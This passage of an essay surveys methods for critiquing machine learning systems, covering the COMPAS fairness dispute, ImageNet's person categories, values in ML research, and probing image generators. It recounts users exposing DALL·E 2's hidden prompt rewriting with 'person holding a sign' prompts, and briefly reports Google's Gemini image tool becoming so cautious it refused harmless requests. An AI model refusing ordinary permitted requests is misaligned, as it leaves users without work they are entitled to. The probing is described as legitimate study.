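A poor target also changes which inputs are worth including. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) compares two models trained to predict costs, using a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One model had 150 inputs, including past spending and demographic details, while the other had only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, whatever the size of the programme, and it also enrolled more Black patients. The extra inputs had mostly helped the larger model identify patients with high costs.

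Criminal justice has a similar problem, because courts care about crime but have records of arrests. Suppose the police make an arrest for one offence in two in a heavily patrolled district, and for one in ten elsewhere. A person with two arrests has then committed roughly four offences if they live and offend in the patrolled district, and roughly twenty if they do so elsewhere. A model given their addresses will correctly predict more future arrests for the person in the patrolled district, although that person seems to commit fewer crimes.

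Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this. With the other inputs held fixed, an input may rise with the recorded outcome but fall with the real one. If it does, and the model's prediction is linear in that input, leaving it out gives better predictions of the real outcome. Nobody observes all crime, so nobody can check this condition directly. When the researchers simulated offending for 25,918 people with felony arrests in a large US county, location data improved predictions under some assumptions about crime and worsened them under others. A critic who says that arrest is a bad stand-in for crime therefore needs a theory of how the arrests came about, and so does a developer who says that it's a good one.

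### COMPAS and two ideas of a fair score

Arrests were also the measure of reoffending in the best-known dispute about algorithmic fairness. In 2016 the US newsroom ProPublica investigated the risk-scoring program COMPAS and explained its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Its reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. They kept only the people scored before trial, matched them with criminal records, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They treated anyone with a medium or high score as flagged.

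Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45 per cent) and 349 of 1,488 White defendants (23 per cent). Among people who did reoffend, it had given a low score to 28 per cent of Black defendants and 48 per cent of White defendants. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made it, replied that a flag meant much the same thing for both groups. In ProPublica's own figures, 63 per cent of flagged Black defendants and 59 per cent of flagged White defendants reoffended.

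ProPublica and Northpointe both calculated correctly, but they emphasized different measures. ProPublica's main figure was the false positive rate (FPR), the share of people flagged among those who don't reoffend. Northpointe's was the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people who reoffend among those flagged. In its reply to the company, ProPublica attributed the disagreement to a difference in perspective. Northpointe's customers are mainly judges, who see a score and want to know how much to trust it. Defendants who won't reoffend have more reason to worry about their chance of getting a high score anyway.

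It would be natural to ask for a program that satisfies everyone, but Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this is usually impossible. Let *p* be the base rate, meaning the share of a group who reoffend, and let the false negative rate (FNR) be the share of reoffenders whom the program misses. In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend and the program correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't reoffend gives

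FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Take a program with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3, and use it on two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Group A (base rate 50%) | Group B (base rate 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged (70% of them) | 350 | 140 |
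| Everyone flagged (70% of whom reoffend) | 500 | 200 |
| People wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

People who would not have reoffended are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, even though flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups and the program catches the same share of reoffenders in each.

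Any repair makes something else worse. The program could flag another 180 people in group B who would not reoffend, which would raise that group's false positive rate to 30 per cent. Of the 380 people then flagged in group B, only 140, or 37 per cent, would reoffend. A judge who read "high risk" the same way for everybody would be treating a 37 per cent risk like a 70 per cent one. Or the program could keep its PPV at 0.7 and lower group A's false positive rate to 7.5 per cent, but according to the equation it would then catch only 17.5 per cent of group A's reoffenders. The conflict goes away if the base rates are equal or if the program never flags anyone wrongly, and neither was true in Broward County.

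The base rates there were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for White defendants. The Black false positive rate was 1.91 times the White one, and the equation splits this ratio into three factors. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.63. COMPAS also flagged 72 per cent of Black reoffenders and 52 per cent of White reoffenders, which contributes 1.38, and the slightly higher PPV for Black defendants contributes 0.85. These factors don't identify what caused the gap, but they show that the disparity ProPublica reported could have arisen without any rule that mentioned race, and that matching Northpointe's standard more exactly would not have removed it.

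ProPublica's data also contained an error. The reporters left out people with less than two years of records if they hadn't reoffended, but kept them if they had. According to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), this inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The error affects the PPV, which depends on how many reoffenders are in the data, but it barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's central finding still holds.

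A deeper problem is that these base rates are rates of arrest. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research from Seattle, where concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for White people doing the same. If something similar happened in Broward County, some of the gap between 51 and 39 per cent reflects policing, and some of the flags that both sides counted as correct were correct only as predictions of what the police would do. ProPublica took its definition of reoffending largely from Northpointe's own documents. That made its criticism hard for the company to dismiss, but it also meant that the debate over fairness measures relied on a target that should itself have been debated.

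ProPublica and its critics together showed that calling COMPAS "unbiased" involves a choice about whose errors matter. Before the dispute, a buyer could have assumed that the word had one meaning. The equation doesn't determine which error rate to equalise, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The choice depends partly on what happens to people with high scores. A false positive is a serious injury where a high score means a longer sentence, but it may do the person some good in the US programmes that use risk scores to decide who gets extra support.

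### What fairness proofs take for granted

Fairness researchers usually state their mathematical assumptions with great care. Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, argues that they do not state their normative assumptions as carefully, and that a sound proof can therefore support an unfair recommendation.

One of Cooper's examples is a study by Srivastava and colleagues, who surveyed people to learn which mathematical definition of fairness best matched their own idea of it. The researchers presented the work as descriptive, but they also argued that the most appropriate definition is the one that reflects what people think is fair in the given context. That argument assumes that people are good judges of fairness and more or less agree about it. Cooper points to affirmative action in the United States, which its supporters consider a remedy for discrimination and some of its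 opponents consider discrimination against White people. Finding out which view is more popular wouldn't show that it is fair.

The other example concerns the supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Dutta and colleagues prove that the trade-off disappears under certain ideal conditions, and attribute its appearance in practice to noisy measurement. A college might want to know about intelligence but have only test scores, which may be a worse guide for disadvantaged students. They propose collecting more features about the disadvantaged group, which improves results for that group and leaves everyone else's unchanged. Cooper objects that collecting data is often a form of surveillance, and that the US authorities have long watched Black, Muslim and Latino people more closely than others. The proposal improves one measure of fairness by placing a burden on the disadvantaged group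 that the measure doesn't include.

This objection doesn't affect the theorem, and it doesn't apply equally in every setting. In a hospital, collecting more data about a neglected group might mean giving patients tests they should have had anyway. Cooper shows that somebody has to make this argument for each use, because the proof doesn't include it. Cooper advises researchers to write down their normative assumptions and vary them, as they already do with mathematical ones, to see whether the conclusion still holds. In the COMPAS case, a good first change would be from "arrest" to "offence".

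### The people in ImageNet

Training data contain a different kind of judgement, because somebody has to decide which categories exist and what belongs in each. ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled pictures, was the standard dataset in machine vision until about 2020. Its makers took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and paid online workers to check which pictures matched each word.

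In *Excavating AI* (2019), the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen examined ImageNet's categories for people. They found a child in sunglasses under "failure, loser" and a young man drinking beer under "alcoholic", along with many racist and sexist labels. They also launched ImageNet Roulette, a website that labelled visitors' own photographs using a model trained on these categories. Besides the plainly insulting labels, Crawford and Paglen objected that classifying people this way assumes character is visible in a face or a pose, when a photograph can't show that a child is a failure.

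Crawford and Paglen exposed categories that ImageNet's makers had let through, but it is less clear how much this reveals about working systems. Most of the models that researchers trained on ImageNet used only the 1,000 categories from its annual competition, and just three of those describe people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. A typical ImageNet model therefore could not have labelled anyone a failure. Crawford and Paglen had to train a model specially to show what the dataset's other categories could do to people.

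ImageNet's team later confirmed much of the criticism. In September 2019 it published a review of 2,832 categories for people. The team judged 1,593 of them potentially offensive and said it would remove them, along with about 600,000 pictures. Of the remaining 1,239, it found that only 158 named something a picture could reliably show. This finding supports the broader objection better than any single insult does, because it means workers also had to guess when labelling pictures for more than a thousand inoffensive categories. The team had begun the review about a year earlier, before ImageNet Roulette became famous, so the removals were not due solely to Crawford and Paglen.

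In 2020, the researchers Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu reported that the image dataset 80 Million Tiny Images used racist and misogynistic slurs as categories. Its creators at MIT then withdrew it. They explained that it had so many images, each only 32 by 32 pixels, that even checking them by hand could not guarantee removing everything offensive.

In *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* (2021), Denton, Hanna and colleagues present a critical history of ImageNet based on the main texts about its creation and influence. They identify three ideas that made such a collection seem sensible: that accumulating more data is good in itself, that computation can settle what pictures mean, and that the work of labelling can stay out of sight. Deleting every offensive category from ImageNet would leave these ideas in place. Because this method studies how people described and justified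 a dataset, it can show that an assumption was available and convenient, but finding out whether it changed a model's behaviour requires other evidence.

The computer scientist Michael Lyons criticized Crawford and Paglen's essay, and two art exhibitions that accompanied it, in *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020). He had helped to create one of the datasets they discussed, a set of photographs of Japanese women posing facial expressions. Lyons accused Crawford and Paglen of contradicting themselves by condemning researchers for using people's faces without permission while exhibiting these photographs without asking the women in them. He also argued that their account of training sets contained serious errors.

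Lyons had a personal stake, but the consent objection is fair immanent critique because it holds Crawford and Paglen to a standard they set for others. It is irrelevant to whether ImageNet labelled a child a failure. The complaint about errors could do more damage, because a critic who reads datasets for their assumptions asks the public to trust a description that few people will check.

### Too many pictures to look at

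Crawford and Paglen could make their case by looking through a dataset's folders. Offert and Phan think that this kind of critique is becoming less effective because datasets have grown by orders of magnitude. Critics can search the LAION datasets only with CLIP, so they already need one model to examine the material used to train others. Offert and Phan also cite the researcher Sara Hooker, who argues that a model's design contributes to harmful results as much as its data do. They conclude that critics should examine the model itself.

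Critics can estimate what is common in a huge dataset by looking at a random sample instead of searching the whole. With a sample of 10,000 pictures, an estimate of the share that show, for example, only White people would be within about one percentage point of the true figure 95 per cent of the time, whether the dataset contains a million pictures or five billion. Rare material is much harder to find this way. If one picture in a million is abusive, a dataset of five billion contains 5,000 of them, but a sample of 10,000 has only about a 1 per cent chance of including even one. The argument about size therefore holds only for rare content, which critics need a search tool to find, and they will miss whatever the tool misses.

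Offert and Phan also object to what dataset critics ask for. Builders of large image collections have often described them as complete, or nearly so. Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, said it would "map out the entire world of objects". In 2022 the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion described their model as a single file that "compresses the visual information of humanity". A critic who lists the kinds of people missing from a dataset seems to accept this ambition and complain only that it hasn't been achieved yet. Offert and Phan call this complicity. They think that image generators which keep producing White people, as DALL·E 2 did, are reproducing Western visual culture all too accurately, and that talk of gaps in the data hides this.

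That is a good reply to critics who only demand more pictures. It doesn't answer Crawford and Paglen's broader objection, because no number of additional photographs would make failure visible. People can also ask for missing images without believing that any collection could represent humanity. If a program for detecting skin cancer was trained on hardly any pictures of dark skin, for example, doctors might ask for more because they would help patients. Offert and Phan concede that critics have few alternatives without better access, resources and training.

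### What machine learning papers praise

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues studied what the research field as a whole treats as good, rather than the datasets or targets of particular systems. Their sample was the 100 most highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's leading conferences, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and noted every property it presented as desirable. They began with a short list of ethical principles and user rights from earlier work, and added other values as they found them.

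The team annotated more than 3,500 sentences from the 100 papers and identified 59 values. Performance appeared in 96 per cent of the papers, generalisation in 89, building on past work in 88, quantitative evidence in 85, efficiency in 84 and novelty in 77. None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight per cent didn't connect the research to any need in society, and only 4 per cent made that connection rigorously. Ninety-eight papers didn't mention possible negative effects, one mentioned them in passing and one discussed them.

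Many of these values sound purely technical, but the study's more interesting findings concern how researchers interpret them. Performance nearly always meant average accuracy, with every case counting equally. Suppose a tenth of a system's users belong to a minority, and the system is right 97 per cent of the time for the majority and 77 per cent for the minority. Its average accuracy is 95 per cent, which would look excellent in a paper. Efficiency could mean making a system cheap enough for a small clinic to run, but only 15 per cent of the papers that valued efficiency valued needing few resources. The benefit these papers usually claimed for efficiency was the ability to handle larger models or more data.

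Birhane and colleagues conclude that researchers define these values in ways that tend to concentrate power. They add that the share of papers with ties to large technology companies more than tripled over the decade, to 66 per cent. The counts alone don't establish that conclusion, and the evidence about which properties the papers praise is much stronger than the evidence about who benefits. Methods that help a large company scale up may also let a university do more with the computers it has, and an author's employer doesn't determine what the method is good for.

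Other readers might also have classified the same sentences differently, so the team had pairs of annotators read 40 per cent of the papers independently. They agreed 87 per cent of the time about whether a value was present. Much of that agreement could be chance, because most values are absent from most sentences. Two people who each marked a random tenth of the values as present would agree 82 per cent of the time. A statistic called kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.45 for the values in each paper, which counts as moderate, 0.60 for the judgements about societal need and 0.79 for those about negative effects. The annotators also ranked the values by how common they were, and a separate measure of agreement on the rankings, which runs from 0 to 1, came to 0.80. The order of the values and the near-absence of negative effects are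 therefore more reliable than the annotation of a particular paper.

The sample has limits too. Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose influential papers, because these both reflect and shape what the field admires, and they don't claim that the percentages hold for machine learning in general. This choice may also have overrepresented papers that emphasise performance, since researchers often cite a method to compare theirs with it, and papers that report record results therefore collect citations. The newest papers in the sample date from 2019, so the figure of 98 per cent describes the period before NeurIPS began requiring authors, in 2020, to include statements about the broader impact of their work. Finding out whether those statements changed what authors value would take a new count.

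### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Critics can find an assumption in papers, datasets and documents only if someone left evidence of it. For *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (2025), Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues interviewed 22 people who work with machine learning, including engineers, data scientists, managers and an ethicist, about how they notice and record their assumptions. They also asked the participants to analyse passages from the documentation of three language models, PaLM 2, BLOOM and Llama 2.

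The interviewees disagreed about what an assumption is. Some thought of assumptions as fixed starting points outside the technical work. One developer said the most basic was that "human behavior can be modeled with numbers", and that without it there would be no work to do. Others thought of them as part of particular decisions about data, models or business goals. These were easier to examine, but people usually did so only after a surprise. A technical lead said his team took some things for granted until a model did better than expected, and then went back to check the features. This habit catches assumptions that produce odd results, but the hospital software produced none by its makers' measure, since it predicted costs accurately for Black and White patients alike.

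Only some organisations kept lists of assumptions, and these seldom gave the reasons for each assumption. One lead said he rewrote an assumption several times until it was short and clear, and later forgot what he had originally meant. A data scientist said he treated the safety reports published with language models as "terms and conditions". Using numbers to assess risk could make things worse. A designer who worked with state organisations described a risk questionnaire that a team could pass even if it proposed a terrible system, provided it wrote a plan for controlling the risks.

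Mothilal and colleagues propose that people should record each assumption together with the conclusion it supports. They demonstrate this on the PaLM 2 report, which includes a standard form with a question about whether the developers had prioritised the perspectives of any particular groups when choosing annotators, the people who label data. The answer was "No". Anyone who treats this answer as a step towards inclusive hiring is assuming a particular idea of inclusion. They are also assuming that favouring some groups would have been worse than doing nothing, and that a process which favours nobody will be inclusive. A critic could dispute any of these assumptions, but only after somebody has spelled them out.

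The study had 22 volunteers, 18 of them from the Global North and most of them men, so it can't show how common these habits are. The researchers also picked people with substantial experience or close involvement in responsible machine learning, who probably think about assumptions more than their colleagues do. If even they keep poor records, critics who rely on documents will often have to reconstruct the reasoning themselves. Mothilal and colleagues warn that an analyst may infer an assumption that the practitioner never consciously made. A critic who finds "No" on a form can show which assumptions the answer depends on, but may never learn whether anyone at the company believed them.

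## Can a single output show what a model assumes?

Critics who find nothing useful in a company's documents can still prompt its system and study the output. In the case described earlier, a few pictures of people holding signs showed that OpenAI was adding words to DALL·E 2 users' prompts.

In *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, OpenAI wrote only that it applied its new technique "at the system level" to prompts that described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". In its own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

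Richard Zhang of Adobe Research was one of the users who asked for signs without supplying text. According to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022), he asked for "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". A similar request for pixel art produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE", and one for a stick figure produced a man with the caption "BLACK MALE". If OpenAI had added the word "black" to the end of Zhang's first prompt, the generator would have drawn exactly what he saw.

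It isn't clear who discovered this first. Offert and Phan credit Andy Baio's post of 18 July. New Scientist used Zhang's pictures but didn't say he was first, and mentioned that others had shared similar results that week. The trick is simple enough that several users may have thought of it independently.

The signs were strong evidence that OpenAI was adding words to prompts, because such pictures would otherwise have been very unlikely. Jamie Simon, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told New Scientist that generated images rarely contain coherent text unless it is in the prompt. Suppose that a generator would write a racial or gender term on such a sign once in 1,000 pictures if it received only the user's words, and once in 10 if it received extra words. A single picture like Zhang's would then be 100 times as probable if OpenAI was adding words. Zhang may have shared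 only his most striking results, but at these invented rates he would have needed about 3,000 attempts to get three such pictures by accident.

An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to New Scientist that the company modified "underspecified" prompts, choosing a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population". The choice of weights is a normative assumption, because OpenAI could instead have matched the people who do a given job or the population of the user's country. Nobody could have learned the weights from a sign, or learned from one picture how often the words appeared. The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases* reports that they appeared only occasionally.

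The signs did show that the change was in the prompt, which mattered for judging OpenAI's announcement. Casey Fiesler, who studies AI ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, told The Daily Beast that the technique was a "band-aid" and that the bias remained inside DALL·E, though she thought it was better than getting only white men. Offert and Phan wrote more sharply that OpenAI had fixed the user and not the model.

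### From hidden to open rewriting

OpenAI made the practice official with its next image generator. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that ChatGPT rewrites a user's request before the generator receives it, partly to add detail and partly to specify what people look like. In an early trial, most of the people in the pictures were white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned the rewriting to describe a wider range of people. The company admits that rewriting can change what a user meant and can carry biases of its own. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none.

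The document also contains a judgement that no picture could have revealed. OpenAI scored several set-ups on how closely they followed its "idealized behavior" in rewriting prompts. The untuned system scored 60.8, and the best one, which passed each prompt through a second language model, scored 77.1. OpenAI launched a simpler version that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and the user's experience. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another, but they show that OpenAI gave up some of the behaviour it wanted for other benefits.

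By December 2023, users could read the rewritten prompts directly, so they no longer needed the old trick of getting the added words to appear on a sign. The trick had also stopped working. When Offert and Phan asked ChatGPT for a lawyer holding an empty sign, it changed the lawyer to a "young East Asian male lawyer" and the sign to "a blank white sign".

Three weeks after launch, Google stopped its Gemini app from generating images of people. Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the app to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those with a particular historical setting. The app had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

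A few of the historical pictures were enough to show that something in Gemini promoted variety without regard to context, but not what it was. Google might have rewritten prompts, as OpenAI did, or trained the model to vary the people it drew, and Raghavan's word "tuning" could cover either. The words OpenAI added to DALL·E 2 prompts had ended up in the picture, where anyone could read them, but Gemini's implausible historical portraits contained no such trace.

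### The case against anecdotes

Most outputs that critics discuss are less informative than the signs. In their short polemic *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, Offert and Dhaliwal (2025) complain that scholars keep asking a chatbot a question, getting a foolish answer and presenting it as a verdict on the technology. They call this "humanities red teaming". In ordinary red teaming, a company invites people to attack its system so that it can fix the weaknesses they find, and a critic who publishes a glitch can end up helping the company in much the same way.

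Offert and Dhaliwal's main example is the human hand. Earlier image generators often drew too many fingers, even when a user asked for "a perfect human hand with five fingers". Many critics built arguments on this fault, and then developers fixed it. An argument that image generators don't understand bodies lost its evidence if it rested on the extra fingers, although its conclusion might still have been true. Offert and Dhaliwal want stronger criticism because they believe that the failures of these systems go much deeper than a few examples suggest. They trace the habit of arguing from such examples to three "casuistries", their term for rationalisations that stretch a theory or a generalisation over cases it doesn't fit.

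*Benchmark casuistry* means judging a system by a single answer when its answers vary. Offert and Dhaliwal connect it with the Turing test, in which a person converses by text and tries to tell a computer from a human. Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the computer correctly after five minutes. (Offert and Dhaliwal paraphrase this as the computer winning 70:30, which seems to reverse the figures.) Critics often remember the test as a single dramatic encounter, but checking Turing's prediction would require many conversations with many interrogators. Offert and Dhaliwal say that humanities scholars rely instead on experiments with a sample of one.

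The *black box casuistry* starts from the idea that nobody can see inside an AI system, so studying its inputs and outputs must be enough to explain it. Offert and Dhaliwal trace this idea to cybernetics and note that it also suits companies, because a mysterious product sounds powerful. They object that developers usually assemble an AI product from parts with a known history, often including whole earlier models, rather than building one sealed network. DALL·E 2, for instance, used CLIP to connect words with pictures and a separate model to generate the pictures. Critics who ignore these parts tend to produce folk theories, which seem to work in practice but have little to do with how the system operates.

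This objection needs a qualification, because the users who asked for empty signs could see only inputs and outputs. They succeeded because they had a specific hypothesis, that OpenAI was altering their prompts, and chose a request whose result would be different if it was. Someone who had only collected strange pictures would probably have concluded that OpenAI had retrained its model.

The *stack casuistry* means treating a system as a fixed pile of components and one bad result as proof of a structural fault. Offert and Dhaliwal discuss it in relation to Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*, an influential book about racism and sexism in search engines. They agree with Noble that the problems are structural and widespread, and say that other kinds of research support this. But they doubt that this can be inferred from a particular search. That inference assumes that everyone who enters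 the same input gets the same output, whereas companies constantly test different versions of their products on different users, and generative models add randomness. A critic who repeats a search a week later may also be using a different system. Offert and Dhaliwal suggest thinking of "pipelines", in which data and models flow into one another and change over time.

Noble's method is easier to defend than this suggests. If a search engine shows a degrading result to someone who looks up their own ethnic group, the result can hurt that person whether or not the next user sees it. A single search is therefore good evidence of an injury, but weaker evidence of how many people suffer it.

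Offert and Dhaliwal conclude that probabilistic systems "necessarily require a probabilistic form of critique". They don't want the humanities to copy technical benchmarks, and they mock studies that try to prove machines can make art by having users choose between two pictures on a screen. They want critics to read whole systems as closely as they read novels. They compare today's critics to a schoolmaster in a Jean Paul story who can't afford books and writes his own, guided only by the titles in a catalogue. They also suspect that much of this criticism reaches only people who already agree with it. They don't explain what a probabilistic critique would involve, but the basic mathematics is simple.

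### How many outputs are enough?

Suppose that a chatbot gives a certain kind of answer in a share *p* of its runs, and that the runs are independent. The chance that the answer is missing from all of *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

| How often the answer occurs | Seen in 1 run | Seen at least once in 20 runs | Seen at least once in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
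| 5% of runs | 5% | 64% | 99.4% |
| 1% of runs | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% of runs | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

A critic who tries a prompt 20 times has a 36 per cent chance of missing an answer that one user in 20 receives. The critic would need 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

By the same formula, if a critic never sees the answer in *n* runs, its rate is probably below about 3/*n*, because at that rate *n* misses in a row would happen only about 5 per cent of the time. After 20 runs without the answer, the rate could still be as high as roughly 15 per cent, and ruling out a rate above 1 per cent takes about 300 runs. The same limit applies to a company that tries its own product a few times and declares it free of a fault.

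A critic can learn little from one striking answer about how often a model gives it. If the answer came on the critic's first attempt, rates below 5 per cent are hard to believe, but any rate from 5 to 100 per cent remains plausible. If the critic kept trying until something shocking appeared, or picked the answer from other people's screenshots, even that lower limit no longer holds. If a million people ask the question daily, an answer that occurs once in 100,000 runs will appear about ten times a day, and each person who gets it can post an honest screenshot.

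So a single output can prove that a mechanism exists if the output would be very unlikely without it, but it can't show how often a tendency appears. Zhang's signs met this condition, but one picture of a white male chief executive doesn't, because a generator with no bias towards white men would also produce many such pictures. Offert and Phan cite research in which DALL·E 2 produced people who looked white and male 97 per cent of the time for prompts such as "CEO" and "Director". Only repeated pictures could support a claim about a rate like this.

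Ten pictures would usually be enough to tell a generator that draws white men half the time from one that draws them 97 per cent of the time. The first would produce ten white men in a row about once in 1,000 attempts, while the second would do so in about 74 per cent of attempts. Telling 50 per cent from 55 per cent would take hundreds of pictures.

Repeating a prompt also accounts for only one source of variation, the language model's randomness. Even with that randomness turned off, a slightly different question may get a very different answer. A thousand runs of one prompt show only how often the model gives each answer to that wording, so systematic audits vary the wording as well.

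### Reading many outputs for their style

Critics who count features of outputs need to know what they are counting. Bajohr agrees that one output is too small a sample to judge a model by, just as one throw can't show whether a die is fair. But he says this doesn't make reading samples wrong, or large-scale measurement the only alternative. A reader who works through many outputs, under different conditions, can acquire what he calls a "probabilistic intuition" for what a system tends to produce. Physicists model waves with equations, while surfers learn to anticipate them from long experience, and neither kind of knowledge replaces the other.

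Bajohr calls his method surface reading, a term he takes from the literary scholars Stephen Best and Sharon Marcus. A surface reader looks first at what a text openly does and only then asks about the machinery or the business behind it. The reader looks for style, meaning a resemblance that becomes visible across a series of texts. Susan Sontag described the taste known as "camp" by listing examples, because no definition captured what they shared. Bajohr proposes something similar for machine-generated text.

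One of Bajohr's two case studies concerns a joke in a 1978 *Nancy* comic strip. A boy with a Bronx accent who works in a fishing shop holds up a cup of bait and says, "They pay me in woims." In 2023, somebody searching for the strip found a long blog post that promised the truth about this form of payment. The post never identified "woims" as worms. It suggested that the word might refer to work–life balance, be a Reddit in-joke, or be a jumbled version of "warm coins", and it cited the novelist Umberto Eco on ambiguity. Bajohr calls this "referential drift", in which a word loses its connection to anything in particular and the text accumulates commentary instead of explaining the word.

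He then offers two explanations without ranking them. Language models divide text into units called tokens, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, has a token for "worms" but splits "woims" into "wo" and "ims". The post may instead read this way because its publisher earned money from advertisements, so a longer text was worth more whether or not it answered the question.

The economic explanation fits better. GPT-4o came out after the post appeared, and Bajohr says that almost any current model would connect "woims" with worms, so splitting the word can't be enough to cause the mistake. He also concedes that nobody knows which model wrote the post, how much a person edited it, or even whether a machine wrote it. Someone later replaced the text. The method is supposed to work across many samples, but here it relies on one sample of uncertain origin. For his other case study, Bajohr used a novel he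 had generated with an open model, so its origin is known, but it is harder for anyone else to repeat the reading.

Surface reading is more convincing as a way of finding things to test. Somebody has to notice that chatbots overuse the word "delve" before anyone counts it. Bajohr cites a study by Kobak and colleagues that looked for such excess vocabulary in biomedical publications. A patient reader might similarly notice that a chatbot treats every disagreement as a failure of communication, a normative assumption that a standard questionnaire could easily miss.

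Intuition alone can't show that the pattern is as common as it feels. Readers who wrongly suspect a text of being machine-made may never get the feedback that would correct them, and people remember the examples that fit. There may not even be one style to learn, because, as Bajohr notes, a model adapts its writing to the prompt. A reader who always asks formal questions could mistake the formality of the answers for the model's usual style.

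### Typical prose as ideology

Leif Weatherby, who teaches German at New York University, argues in *ChatGPT Is an Ideology Machine* (Jacobin, 2023) that the most revealing feature of machine-written text is its blandness. The article opens with a message that Vanderbilt University's diversity office sent after a shooting at Michigan State University, urging its community to come together and promote "a culture of inclusivity". A footnote credited ChatGPT with the first draft, and the office apologised the next day after an outcry. Weatherby found only the footnote remarkable, because the rest of the message was boilerplate.

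ChatGPT generates text by predicting likely words, so it is well suited to producing what an institution would normally say. If it can draft an acceptable message of grief from standard phrases, an ideology critic can use the draft to see what such messages take for granted, for instance that the proper response to a shooting is to reaffirm the university's values. According to the article, systems like ChatGPT bring ideology to the surface "quantitatively" for the first time.

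*Language machines* (Weatherby, 2025) offers a theory of language that supports this. It draws on the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who held that a word gets its meaning from its relations to all the other words in a language, not from the thing it refers to. A language model learns such relations from a huge amount of text. The book compares them to a weather map, with the model drawing the next word from those that "show up hot" (quoted in REINCANTAMENTO, *Drop #51. Poetics is All You Need*). Weatherby rejects what he calls remainder humanism, the habit of defending whatever machines supposedly can't do yet, and critics who relied on extra fingers shared this habit.

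*Language Machines* develops its ideas about ideology less than its ideas about language. Kirschenbaum (2025), in *Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines*, writes that the final chapter and conclusion "gesture" towards treating models as latent ideologies and rhetoric as the discipline for studying them. He also points out that the book is about language in general but takes its examples only from English and German.

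In some cases, a critic can take Weatherby's word "quantitatively" literally. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, and some developers let users see the figures. If a model gave "she" a probability of 80 per cent and "he" 10 per cent after "The nurse picked up the phone and said that", a critic could read both numbers from one query instead of running the prompt hundreds of times, though they would apply only to that sentence.

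Ordinary chatbot prose is a less reliable measure. Suppose that 60 per cent of the statements in a model's training data call for unity after a shooting and 40 per cent call for stricter gun laws. A model that learned these proportions exactly but always chose the likelier continuation would call for unity every time, so its answers would suggest that everyone in a divided culture agreed.

It is also unclear whose culture the model has learned. In an interview with Robin Manley, Weatherby says language models provide "quantitative access" to the distribution of meanings in a culture, "however partial and imperfect". He suspects they favour the present and give too much weight to internet memes. He also says companies add aims such as safety, which fit awkwardly with what the model learned from text.

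Those additions make it hard to read a culture's assumptions from typical outputs. After July 2022, a user who asked DALL·E 2 for a chief executive might have received a picture of a Black woman. Anyone who took it as a sample of the training images would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how that culture pictures power, because OpenAI had added the words that produced it. Chatbot prose has the same problem. If a model answers every political question by praising compromise, the habit might come from millions of newspaper editorials or from a few pages of instructions to the people who rated its replies, and a critic couldn't tell which by reading more of its answers.

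## Can controlled tests reveal values that a model does not state?

In a behavioural audit, a critic changes one detail of a question, keeps everything else the same, and compares the model's answers to the two versions. The design comes from labour economics. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recounts how researchers sent employers identical résumés under different names, and the White-sounding names got more calls back than the Black-sounding ones.

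A language model's answers vary from run to run, so the auditor has to compare rates. Suppose the retailer's model recommends an interview in 60 of 100 runs with one address and in 50 of 100 with another. If the address made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the counts were 600 and 500 out of 1,000, chance would produce a gap at least that large less than once in 100,000 times.

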